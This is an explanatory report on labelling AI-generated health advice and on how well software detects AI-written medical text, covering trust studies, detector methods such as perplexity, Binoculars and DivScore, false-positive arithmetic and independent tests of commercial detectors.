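Readers cannot rely on common sense to tell good advice from bad once a label has made them wary. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants accurate advice that goes against expectations, such as managing chest discomfort as acid reflux when other facts made a heart attack unlikely. People rated such advice less credible than advice that matched their expectations (3.12 against 3.46 out of 5), and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. The stated source did not significantly change this. A reader who sees an AI label and asks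 whether the advice sounds right may therefore reject advice that corrects a common mistake.

A general loss of trust can do harm. Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 AI answers are sound and 10 are harmful, and that each has ten readers. Without a label, 80% of readers follow the advice. With a label, 70% do, whether the answer is sound or harmful. Ten fewer people then follow harmful advice, but 90 fewer follow sound advice. The label does good overall only if following a harmful answer is more than nine times as bad as ignoring a sound one. That could be true in emergencies, but it is unlikely for advice on stretching a sore back.

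Now suppose the 100 items are videos of synthetic doctors selling supplements, and 90 are harmful. The same label stops nine people from following bad advice for every one it deters from following good advice. A label that only identifies content as AI-generated therefore does the most good where AI content is mostly bad, and can do harm where it is mostly good. People put off by the label lose little if they call a doctor instead, but may end up worse off if they turn to a human influencer.

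*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a study of texts that debunked health misinformation. An "AI-written" label made the texts seem less persuasive, whether AI or a human had written them. A public health agency that used AI to draft accurate corrections and said so might therefore convince fewer people than one that did not disclose it.

### What happens to everything without a label

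When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The evidence comes from warnings about disputed content, so it may not fully apply to labels that only name AI as the source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that AI labels will also lead readers to assume a human wrote anything unlabelled and trust it more, even when it is false.

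A study of images, summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), supports this concern. It found that AI labels made people more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims shown with unlabelled images made by humans. In a health feed, labels on other people's videos could make viewers more receptive to a human influencer promoting a false cancer cure, or to an AI-generated doctor whose maker had left the label off.

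Readers already tend to assume a human author. In the Duke survey, satisfaction did not differ significantly between replies with a human author's name and replies with no note. A label's effect may also depend on whether readers expect a mix of AI and human writing, which social media now contains. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered their trust only when they believed the set contained both AI and human profiles.

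### The patient's right to know

Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients should be told who or what wrote a message, even if knowing doesn't improve their decisions. They say that patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including the source of a message, and that hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over patients. They also cite ethicists who derive a duty to disclose from respect for patients' autonomy, regardless of how disclosure affects satisfaction.

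This is a strong argument against hiding AI's role to get better ratings. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a model's answers won the most trust when they were labeled as human, but few people would conclude that hospitals should label them that way. The argument holds even if labels don't help patients sort good advice from bad, because a patient may want to know who is answering for other reasons, such as deciding how much to reveal or whether to ask for a phone call.

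Cavalier and colleagues also cite the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby's counterargument that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while a full technical explanation may overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to make the right decisions. This is more an objection to poor notices than to telling patients, since one short sentence is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. Another option is to let each patient choose whether to be told, which Cavalier and colleagues consider ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice.

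Even a short notice can mislead patients, and the one they like best may tell them the least. Cavalier and colleagues asked patients to rank five notices. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, named Dr. T. as the writer, "with the support of automated tools". It does not mention AI, and if Dr. T. only approved a draft, it is also wrong about who did the writing.

Disclosing AI use also lowers people's opinion of the person who discloses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians who mentioned using AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic than those who did not, even if they used it only for administration. Willingness to book an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 points for administrative use and to about 3.15 for diagnosis or treatment. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people lost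 trust by disclosing AI use, whether or not they had to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure therefore gives an advantage to doctors who keep quiet, which is one reason to make disclosure a legal duty.

A patient's right to know who wrote a medical message is mainly a claim on those who already know, such as the clinic that sent it, and they can tell the patient without any software. Detection becomes relevant when they stay silent or lie, but an outsider with a detector can only estimate who wrote the message. If the detector wrongly labels a doctor's message as AI-written, the patient is misinformed too.

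## How does software detect AI-generated medical text?

Most detectors either learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing or measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Detectors that learn from examples have scored above 95% on medical texts, though mainly on texts very similar to their examples. Detectors that measure predictability can work without labelled examples, but several leading ones do poorly on biomedical writing. Most of the evidence comes from abstracts, hospital notes and clinical reports, and little of it from answers to patients.

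### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. To build one that recognises generated text, developers collect many texts of known origin and label each one "human" or "generated". Software then turns the texts into numbers, for instance by giving each word a value that is high if the word is common in that text but rare in the rest of the collection. Training adjusts the classifier's calculations so that its output matches as many of the labels as possible. Developers leave some texts out of training and use them to test the classifier.

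The classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as "generated". Masih, Afzal and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying human vs. AI text with machine learning and explainable transformer models*, trained classifiers on 20,000 texts on general subjects, half of them by ChatGPT. The best classifier was 96.1% accurate. They raised its threshold to 0.957 to ensure that at least 90% of the texts it flagged were generated. A threshold that high flags fewer human texts by mistake but misses more generated ones.

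A classifier uses any difference that helps it match the labels, even one unrelated to who wrote the text. In Masih and colleagues' collection, the human texts averaged 150 words and the generated ones 67. They report that the classifier worked well across text lengths, but it could also have used subject matter. Common terms included "people" and "electoral college" in the human texts, and "data" and "provide" in the generated ones. A classifier that relied on such differences would do worse on a collection where people and ChatGPT wrote about the same topics.

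Tools meant to find false medical statements can make a similar mistake. *MedFabric* (2026) points out that earlier tests for these tools paired true statements written by people with false ones written by AI. A tool could therefore pass by recognising AI style without checking any facts. In real use, it might flag accurate advice from a chatbot and miss a false claim written by a person.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

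A zero-shot detector uses a language model's statistics and needs no labelled examples. The basic statistic is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each token, calculates how probable that token is given everything before it. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the formula is:

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L) / L ]

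The quantity −ln p is a token's surprisal. It is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity takes the average surprisal and converts it back from a logarithm. Here is the calculation for the sentence "Drink plenty of water", with made-up probabilities and each word treated as one token:

| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0.05 | 3.00 |
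| plenty | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The average surprisal is 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing between three equally likely words each time. If the last word is instead "broth", with a probability of 0.005, its surprisal is 5.30, which raises the average to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10.

Language models write by picking likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the words are to a language model. People more often choose unlikely words. A simple detector therefore flags any text whose perplexity falls below some threshold. The model that wrote the text is usually unknown, so the detector calculates perplexity with a stand-in model.

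Perplexity also depends on the subject and the type of text. "Take one tablet twice a day with food" is very predictable even when a doctor writes it, while a model's report on a rare disease may contain many unexpected words. More elaborate detectors try to correct for this by estimating how much perplexity to expect from the text.

One way to do that is with entropy, which is the average surprisal of a model's possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "water" and "fluids" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives "water" 99% and "fluids" 1%, the entropy is 0.06. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal under one model when another model chooses the next word.

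*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wang, Rushing and colleagues, 2026) divides zero-shot detectors into three families. Single-model detectors use statistics such as perplexity or entropy directly. Resampling detectors have a model rewrite parts of the text and check how closely the original resembles the result. Dual-model detectors compare the probabilities from two models. Binoculars, for example, compares a text's surprisal (how improbable the text is under a model) with the cross-entropy between its two models (how improbable one model's predictions are under the other). If the surprisal is no higher than the cross-entropy, Binoculars treats the text as probably generated. Comparing the two should make Binoculars fairer to a doctor writing about a rare disease, since an unusual subject tends to raise both numbers.

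### The first medical detectors

Liao and colleagues tried both methods in 2023. They took 2,200 human-written medical abstracts and 2,200 radiology reports, and had ChatGPT write 8,800 texts for each set. They showed ChatGPT an example from the collection and asked it to continue a text, because they thought continuations would sound more human than answers to questions.

ChatGPT's abstracts contained 15,782 different words and the human abstracts 22,889, even though there were four times as many ChatGPT abstracts. Numbers made up 1.8% of the words in ChatGPT's abstracts and 3.6% in the human ones. Doctors tend to be specific, about the size of a tumour, for example, whereas ChatGPT wrote in more general terms. ChatGPT also used more conjunctions and put linked phrases closer together, which made its text read more smoothly. Sentiment-analysis software rated 20.2% of ChatGPT's abstracts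 as positive, compared with 8.2% of the human ones.

Liao and colleagues then tested four detectors. The first applied a threshold to perplexity scores from BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. It was close to a zero-shot detector, but the researchers used labelled texts to find the best threshold. The second was a decision tree, which applies up to four successive yes-or-no tests to the words in a text. For abstracts, useful words included "further", "outcomes" and "highlights". The third, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees. The fourth was BERT, an older language model that the researchers fine-tuned to sort the texts. It could use word order and context as well as vocabulary, and gave weight to linking words such as "therefore".

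| Detector | F1 score, abstracts | F1 score, radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 84.7% | 74.0% |
| Decision tree | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| XGBoost | 95.7% | 92.4% |
| BERT | 98.2% | 95.6% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are AI-generated, and recall, the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flags (also called the true positive rate). F1 equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a detector flags 100 texts, of which 90 are AI-generated, and misses another 30 AI-generated texts, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 82%. F1 is high only if both measures are high, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

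The mix of texts in the test also matters, and Liao and colleagues' paper describes it unclearly. It lists four groups of data, each with 2,200 human texts and 8,800 generated ones, but 8,800 is also the total number of generated texts in each dataset, so each group probably contained 2,200 of each kind. If four in five texts had been generated, a program that always answered "ChatGPT" would have been 80% accurate, which is better than the perplexity detector's 74.3% on radiology reports.

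The results show that a trained classifier can recognise ChatGPT's style in two kinds of text, neither written for patients. All the texts were in English, and no other chatbot was tested. The classifiers may also have learned differences in layout. "Impression", the usual heading for a radiologist's conclusions, was one of the most useful words for XGBoost, which suggests that ChatGPT and the radiologists used headings differently.

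### Detectors on answers to patients

Ojo and colleagues found detection much harder when they tested software on MEDIC, their collection of answers to patients' questions written by doctors, reworded from doctors' answers, or generated by ChatGPT. They gave five language models the answers and descriptions of the possible labels, and each model had to choose the best label for each answer.

The best model, BART, had an F1 score of 0.58 at distinguishing doctors' answers from ChatGPT's, and 0.52 at distinguishing doctors' original answers from the reworded ones. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5. When models had to distinguish all three kinds of answer, the best F1 score was 0.43. Another model, XLM-R, correctly labelled 53% of the answers from doctors and ChatGPT but had an F1 score of only 0.40, apparently because it gave almost every answer the same label.

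These results are consistent with those of Liao and colleagues, because the software had a different task. Liao and colleagues trained their best classifiers on thousands of labelled texts. The models tested on MEDIC had no such training, and their earlier training hadn't taught them what a ChatGPT answer looks like. Ojo and colleagues' "zero-shot" method also has little in common with perplexity detectors. It matches the meaning of a text to a label such as "doctor", and a ChatGPT answer about heart rate means much the same as a doctor's.

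The scores rose sharply once the software had examples to learn from. In a second paper, *Evaluating Embeddings for One-Shot Classification of Doctor-AI Consultations* (2024), Ojo, Gelbukh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one example of each kind of MEDIC answer. The best combination of methods distinguished doctors' answers from ChatGPT's with 96.4% accuracy. The best combination for telling doctors' original answers from reworded versions reached 83.6%.

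That is a surprisingly good result from two examples, but it probably overstates the method's accuracy. The researchers tried seven classifiers with six ways of turning words into numbers, and the best of the 42 combinations probably did well partly by luck. Another combination distinguished doctors from ChatGPT with only 57% accuracy. Accuracy on original and reworded answers ranged from about 45% to 84%. A hospital or platform would have to choose a combination before knowing which would perform best.

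Software can also distinguish doctors' answers from ChatGPT's in MEDIC fairly easily if it uses the right features. ChatGPT so often told patients to see a professional that "healthcare" and "professional" were among its most common words, and a classifier could identify many of its answers from them. Anyone who wanted to disguise a ChatGPT answer could delete that advice.

More training data helped further. In *Doctor or AI?* (2024), Ojo, Adebanji and colleagues report that a neural network built for consultation answers was 98.74% accurate on the simplest of three data sets and 94.63% accurate on the most difficult. The evidence from MEDIC suggests that trained software can recognise ChatGPT's medical answers, at least in the style ChatGPT used at the time. The first MEDIC paper warns that this may not last, because models' writing styles keep changing and there may not be enough new data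 to retrain the classifiers.

### Why specialist text confuses general detectors

Zero-shot detectors should not need constant retraining. But most rely on general-purpose language models, and Chen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *DivScore* that this is a weakness in medicine and law. If the detector's model handles a specialist field poorly, it may predict human and generated text about equally well.

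Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about detectors that score a text by its likelihood. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. According to the theorem, the detector does better as this quantity grows:

(divergence of human writing from the source model) − (divergence of the detector's model from the source model)

A detector works well if the gap between human writing and the writing of the source model, which generated the text, is large, and the gap between the detector's own model and the source model is small. In medicine, a good source model writes much like a doctor, so the first gap is small. A general-purpose detector model doesn't imitate that writing well, so the second gap is large. Subtracting the second gap from the first then leaves a smaller margin, which can even be negative.

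Chen and colleagues designed their own detector, DivScore, to reduce the second term by adapting a model to the field. They started with Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, answer a collection of legal questions and 22,000 medical questions that GPT-4o had written. They then fine-tuned a copy of Mistral on the answers to teach it how an AI system writes about medicine and law, and kept the original unchanged.

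DivScore uses both versions to score a text:

DivScore = entropy under the adapted model ÷ cross-entropy between the general and adapted models

A low score suggests that AI wrote the text. The adapted model predicts generated text well, so the entropy is low. The general model predicts it less well, so the two models' predictions differ more and the cross-entropy tends to be high. For texts about research papers in PubMed, the average entropy was 0.37 for generated texts and 1.21 for human ones, while the cross-entropies were close together, at 4.56 and 4.42. The average scores were 0.08 and 0.28, and almost all of the separation came from the entropy. For hospital notes, both the entropy and the cross-entropy helped separate generated text from human text.

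When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human-written medical and legal texts instead of AI-generated ones, the detector did worse than with no adaptation at all. The model evidently had to learn how AI systems write about medicine, as well as the subject itself. DivScore therefore needs thousands of examples of generated writing, though it does not need labelled pairs of human and generated texts. Developers may have to produce new examples as AI models change.

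### A high AUROC can hide a poor detector

Chen and colleagues tested DivScore on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 generated counterparts for each combination of text type and source model. The medical texts were hospital notes and answers to questions about PubMed papers. For each test, they report AUROC and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random generated text as more machine-like than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate here is the share of generated texts that the detector catches if it may wrongly flag no more than one human text in 1,000.

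| Text and source model | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, caught | DivScore, AUROC | DivScore, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, GPT-4o | 0.983 | 68.4% | 0.999 | 90.4% |
| Hospital notes, o3-mini | 0.947 | 14.3% | 1.000 | 99.6% |
| Hospital notes, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 99.7% | 1.000 | 98.8% |
| Hospital notes, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.891 | 8.3% | 1.000 | 98.8% |
| PubMed, GPT-4o | 0.954 | 5.1% | 0.999 | 94.5% |
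| PubMed, o3-mini | 0.846 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 99.5% |
| PubMed, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.997 | 35.1% | 1.000 | 99.1% |
| PubMed, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.902 | 0.0% | 1.000 | 99.9% |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most generated texts. On PubMed texts by GPT-4o, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.954 but detected only about one generated text in 20. In another result, the AUROC was 0.997 but the detection rate was only 35.1%.

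A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no generated texts when few false positives are allowed. Suppose it ranks 1,000 generated texts as more machine-like than 950 human texts but less machine-like than 50 other human texts. It would rank a random pair of one generated and one human text correctly 95% of the time, so its AUROC is 0.95. But to flag at most one human text, it needs a threshold above 49 of those 50, which is also above every generated text, so it catches none of them.

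AUROC describes how well a detector separates typical texts, while the catch rate at a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the most machine-like human texts. Medicine has many such texts because doctors often use standard formats and phrases. AUROC may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how much of a large collection is generated. The catch rate at a low false positive rate is far more relevant to a doctor whose message might be wrongly labeled as AI-written, although the number of false accusations also depends on how common generated texts are.

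The catch rates are less precise than they look. With 1,000 human texts, a 0.1% limit on false positives allows only one, so one or two unusual texts can move the threshold. Chen and colleagues also report two sets of figures for DivScore on GPT-4o's texts. In their main results, DivScore caught 90.4% of the hospital notes and 94.5% of the PubMed texts. In a later comparison, before any attempt to disguise the texts, it caught 96.4% of the notes and 85.8% of the PubMed texts. Both sets are far better than Binoculars' results on PubMed texts, but a difference of a few points between two detectors would be weak evidence that one is better.

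Some older methods beat Binoculars on certain texts. Log-rank, which checks how high each word ranked in a model's list of likely next words, caught 59.9% of GPT-4o's PubMed texts. A classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise its 2019 model GPT-2 caught 82.3% of DeepSeek-R1's PubMed texts, but only 0.6% of the same model's hospital notes. Testing that classifier on PubMed texts alone would not have revealed how badly it did on hospital notes.

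### Medical detectors in 2026

The case for trained classifiers has become stronger. *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026) used 4,212 medical reports in English and French, from published case reports to discharge letters. One model extracted the clinical facts from each report, and another, Microsoft's Phi-4, wrote a new report from those facts. The original and new reports covered the same patient, so a classifier couldn't rely on differences in subject matter.

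Four physicians and five medical students correctly identified the origin of 60% of the reports they judged. A classifier built on the language model EuroBERT was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when the researchers retrained it on reports without punctuation, so it didn't rely mainly on punctuation. The researchers attribute its success largely to word choice. No single word distinguished Phi-4's reports, but small differences in the frequency of many words together seem to have done so.

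Rouhizadeh and colleagues call the contrast a paradox because people become less able to tell who wrote the reports as the reports improve, while software still can. They conclude that hospitals should have to use automated detection to keep AI errors from spreading. The results don't support that strong a conclusion, because the classifier would flag an accurate report by Phi-4 as readily as one with a dangerous mistake. The researchers also trained and tested it only on Phi-4's reports, so its 98% accuracy may not hold at a hospital that uses another model.

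The French reports give another reason for doubt. The researchers couldn't find enough French transcripts of doctors' dictation, so they translated English ones with DeepL, a machine translation service, and had bilingual medical students check them. They counted these translations as human-written. The classifier was still 98% accurate on the French transcripts, even though a machine had chosen most of the words in both groups. It had apparently learned to recognize Phi-4's writing rather than machine writing in general.

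Newer results for zero-shot detectors are less encouraging. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested them on text from five models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. On answers to biomedical research questions from PubMedQA, which Chen and colleagues had also used, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The best detector used plain entropy, one of the oldest methods, and reached 0.70.

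Wang and colleagues attribute much of the decline to instructions. Dual-model detectors do well when a model continues a passage, but chatbots write in response to a request. When a model follows an instruction, the cross-entropy of its text falls while the surprisal stays about the same. This narrows the gap that Binoculars relies on, so generated text looks more like human writing. The detector can't correct for this because it has no access to the instruction.

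This may not explain the whole drop from the figures that Chen and colleagues reported. The source models were different, and Wang and colleagues ran the detectors mainly on Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, to imitate a detector much weaker than the chatbot. They did not include DivScore, so it is unclear how well it detects text from newer models.

Their own detector, RelPPR, tracks how entropy, or uncertainty about the next word, rises and falls through a text. They expected people to spread information fairly evenly, to help readers follow. Models instead alternate between stretches where the next word is obvious and points where the text could go in several directions, often at words such as "however". RelPPR measures how far each entropy peak rises above the dips around it, adds up the results and divides by the total entropy.

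Suppose a model's entropy at five successive words is 0.2, 1.0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. The two peaks stand out by 0.8 and 0.5, and the total entropy is 2.4, so the score is 1.3 ÷ 2.4, or 0.54. For a smoother text with entropies of 0.4, 0.5, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.5, the total is also 2.4, but each peak stands out by only 0.05, so the score is 0.04. A detector based only on average entropy couldn't distinguish the two texts, but RelPPR would rate the first as much more likely to be generated.

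RelPPR worked well on most subjects. Its average AUROC across seven data sets was 0.87, the highest in the comparison. It scored 0.97 on ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, but only 0.56 on PubMedQA. Human writing full of technical terms also has sharp peaks in entropy, so Wang and colleagues warn that RelPPR may wrongly flag technical writing as AI-generated.

Detectors can do well on some specialist text. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tested them on Chinese texts in five fields. Both trained classifiers and zero-shot detectors did best on law and generally did worse on news and literature. The difficulty of detection seems to depend on the language, the type of document and the detector, as well as on the amount of jargon.

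A detector like RelPPR might do much better on the texts that matter most to patients than the PubMedQA result suggests. A chatbot's explanation of acid reflux for a general reader is probably more like a plain-language answer on Reddit than a summary of a research paper. But Wang and colleagues did not test health advice written for patients, and a detector's score on one kind of text has so far been a poor predictor of its score on another.

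## Do detectors work well enough to act on?

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on essays, news and reviews of a few hundred words. They are accurate enough to estimate how much of a large collection AI wrote, or to pick out texts for a closer look, but not to prove that a particular doctor used AI. Many free detectors are far worse. Independent tests of commercial detectors have not included answers to patients, so it is uncertain how well the good results carry over to medical advice.

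### How half of all flags can be wrong

Suppose a health website holds 10,000 answers, and a model wrote 500 of them. A detector catches 95% of generated answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It flags 475 of the 500 generated answers and 475 of the 9,500 human ones. Half of its flags are wrong, although it classifies 95% of the answers correctly.

The cause is the low base rate, meaning the share of all the answers that are in fact AI-generated. Human answers outnumber generated ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the human answers produces as many flags as a high catch rate on the others. The general formula is:

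share of flags that are correct = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ [true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If a model had written half of the 10,000 answers, the same detector would flag 4,750 generated answers and 250 human ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. A detector's flags will therefore be more reliable for a set of videos that are mostly AI-made, such as TikTok's top results for "health tips", than for doctors' ordinary messages.

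Lowering the false positive rate also helps, but the detector may then catch very little AI-generated text. The second row below resembles Chen and colleagues' result for Binoculars on GPT-4o's biomedical texts. The third uses the best recent figures for general writing, from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026).

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Generated answers flagged (of 500) | Human answers flagged (of 9,500) | Flags that are correct |
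|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 25 | about 10 | about 70% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 485 | about 1 | 99.8% |

The detector in the second row misses 475 of the 500 generated answers. Its flags are more trustworthy than those in the first row, but readers of the website would hardly notice a difference.

### Who pays for which mistake

A platform that only adds labels can tolerate some false flags, because the post stays up and its author can appeal. Misses may be worse, since an unlabeled synthetic doctor can reach millions of people. False flags become more serious if the platform also closes accounts or stops payments, because each one then takes away someone's audience or income.

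For a regulator, false accusations are usually worse than missed violations. A publisher who hides AI use once will probably do it again, which gives the regulator another chance to catch it. A regulator that fines an honest publisher may lose in court and discredit the rule.

A wrongly accused doctor suffers all the harm of the error and gains nothing from the detector's high catch rate. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw said she had written it all herself, but decided not to contest the flag over a minor job. A doctor might find a flag harder to ignore, since patients and employers could take it as evidence of dishonesty.

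Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that users set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they are willing to accept, before choosing a detector. Users then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram was the only one of four detectors that still caught AI text reliably.

### Independent tests of commercial detectors

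Companies that sell detectors claim near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists some of these claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram, and 99.76% accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate for GPTZero. Outside researchers have found lower but still impressive accuracy.

Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, along with AI versions of similar length and content. On medium and long passages, the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts. The open-source detector, built to recognise GPT-2, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the type of text. These figures make all four detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers tuned each detector's threshold on the same passages.

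Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors at their default settings. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages from before 2022. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught almost everything that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple request. But they missed 10–18% of the passages in which the models imitated a particular author's style, and about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranks Pangram first and GPTZero second, and notes that Originality.ai tends to flag too much human text.

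In December 2026, Desai and colleagues reported results on 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model prompted to judge each text, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram, so the study is not fully independent, but its findings hardly favor the company. It found that general-purpose models now match Pangram's detector, and that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol can do the detection for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

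A detector that raises no false flags in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. With no false flags in 495 passages, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, which would mean about 57 false flags among the website's 9,500 human answers. With none in 9,687, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03%, or about three false flags among those answers. Both calculations assume that the website's answers resemble the test documents.

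Detectors may not work well enough to act on. Chen and colleagues showed that detectors that do well on general text can fail on hospital notes and biomedical writing, though they did not test commercial products, which may perform better. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites evidence from 2023 that false positive rates on human-written medical manuscripts reached about 8% for some types of journal.

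### Newer models and disagreement between detectors

So far, the leading commercial detectors still catch text from new AI models. Besides the Epoch AI results, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught all the study's texts from three recent models. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories from after the models were trained than on older fiction.

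Detector makers have to keep updating their products, though, and not every company keeps up with every model. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested the commercial detector Plagramme on Czech texts. Plagramme missed 1% of the texts written by GPT-4o mini and 35% of those written by Meta's Llama 3.1. A company can therefore truthfully advertise a 1% miss rate even if its customers are checking text from a model that its detector misses far more often.

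Outside the laboratory, nobody knows for certain which texts are AI-generated, and good detectors can disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first 500 as human and 10 of the second 500 as at least partly AI. Both detectors were older versions, but at least one of them was wrong about each of those 118 articles. A newspaper accused of using AI in any of the 108 could have cited GPTZero's result in its defence.

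### Short answers

Doctors often write briefly, and the physicians' answers in the comparison of answers about medicines described earlier had a median length of 77 words. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on Amazon reviews of about that length. GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of the human-written ones, Originality.ai 1.7% and Pangram 0.5%. At these rates, GPTZero would wrongly flag about 226 of the website's 9,500 human answers and Pangram about 48. GPTZero also missed up to 7% of short generated texts.

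Detectors do worse on texts under 50 words, although Pangram still did fairly well, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas work. Some open-source detectors fail badly at about that length. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found that one flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Another wrongly flagged few human texts, but the share of AI texts it caught fell from 72% to 32%.

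Most detectors therefore come with a recommended minimum length. Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to universities, suggests 300 words. A website that followed this advice could not check a typical 77-word answer.

### Text by people and models together

Detection also gets harder when a person writes a text and a model rewrites it. Perrone and Romano (2026) measured how much harder in *ARB*, a benchmark released in July. They took 1,800 human texts and had four small models write matching texts. The models then rewrote both the human texts and their own. Perrone and Romano set each detector to flag no more than 1% of the original human texts.

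| Text | Caught by Fast-DetectGPT | Caught by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Written by a model and rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person and rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Rewriting made both human and AI texts harder to detect, but the effect was far larger for human texts. A clinic that wanted to find every use of AI would miss most of the rewritten human texts. That may not be a failure, because many patients would still call an answer the doctor's if the doctor worked out the advice and used a model only to improve the prose.

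Commercial detectors sometimes make the opposite mistake. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) studied peer reviews, the reports that scientists write on each other's papers. Some conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their language but not to write the review. The researchers took reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as "AI", and GPTZero 3.4%, although both products also offer the label "mixed". The rates were 0% and 1% on untouched human reviews, but the companies may have trained their detectors on those reviews.

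Saha and colleagues point out that one large AI conference received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% false positive rate would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations, and even 0.1% would mean 75. False positive rates can be much higher in other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 88% of human-written Arabic articles after certain models had polished them.

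The closest evidence from medicine comes from *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o produce four other versions of each of 30 introductions from articles on medical simulation, a method of training health professionals. Three free detectors then estimated what percentage of each text was AI-generated.

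| Version | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 6.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Lightly edited by AI | 20.2% | 24.8% | 3.0% |
| Heavily edited by AI | 43.1% | 45.1% | 11.5% |
| Written by AI from the authors' points | 89.9% | 85.6% | 62.5% |
| Written by AI from the title alone | 92.5% | 92.4% | 50.0% |

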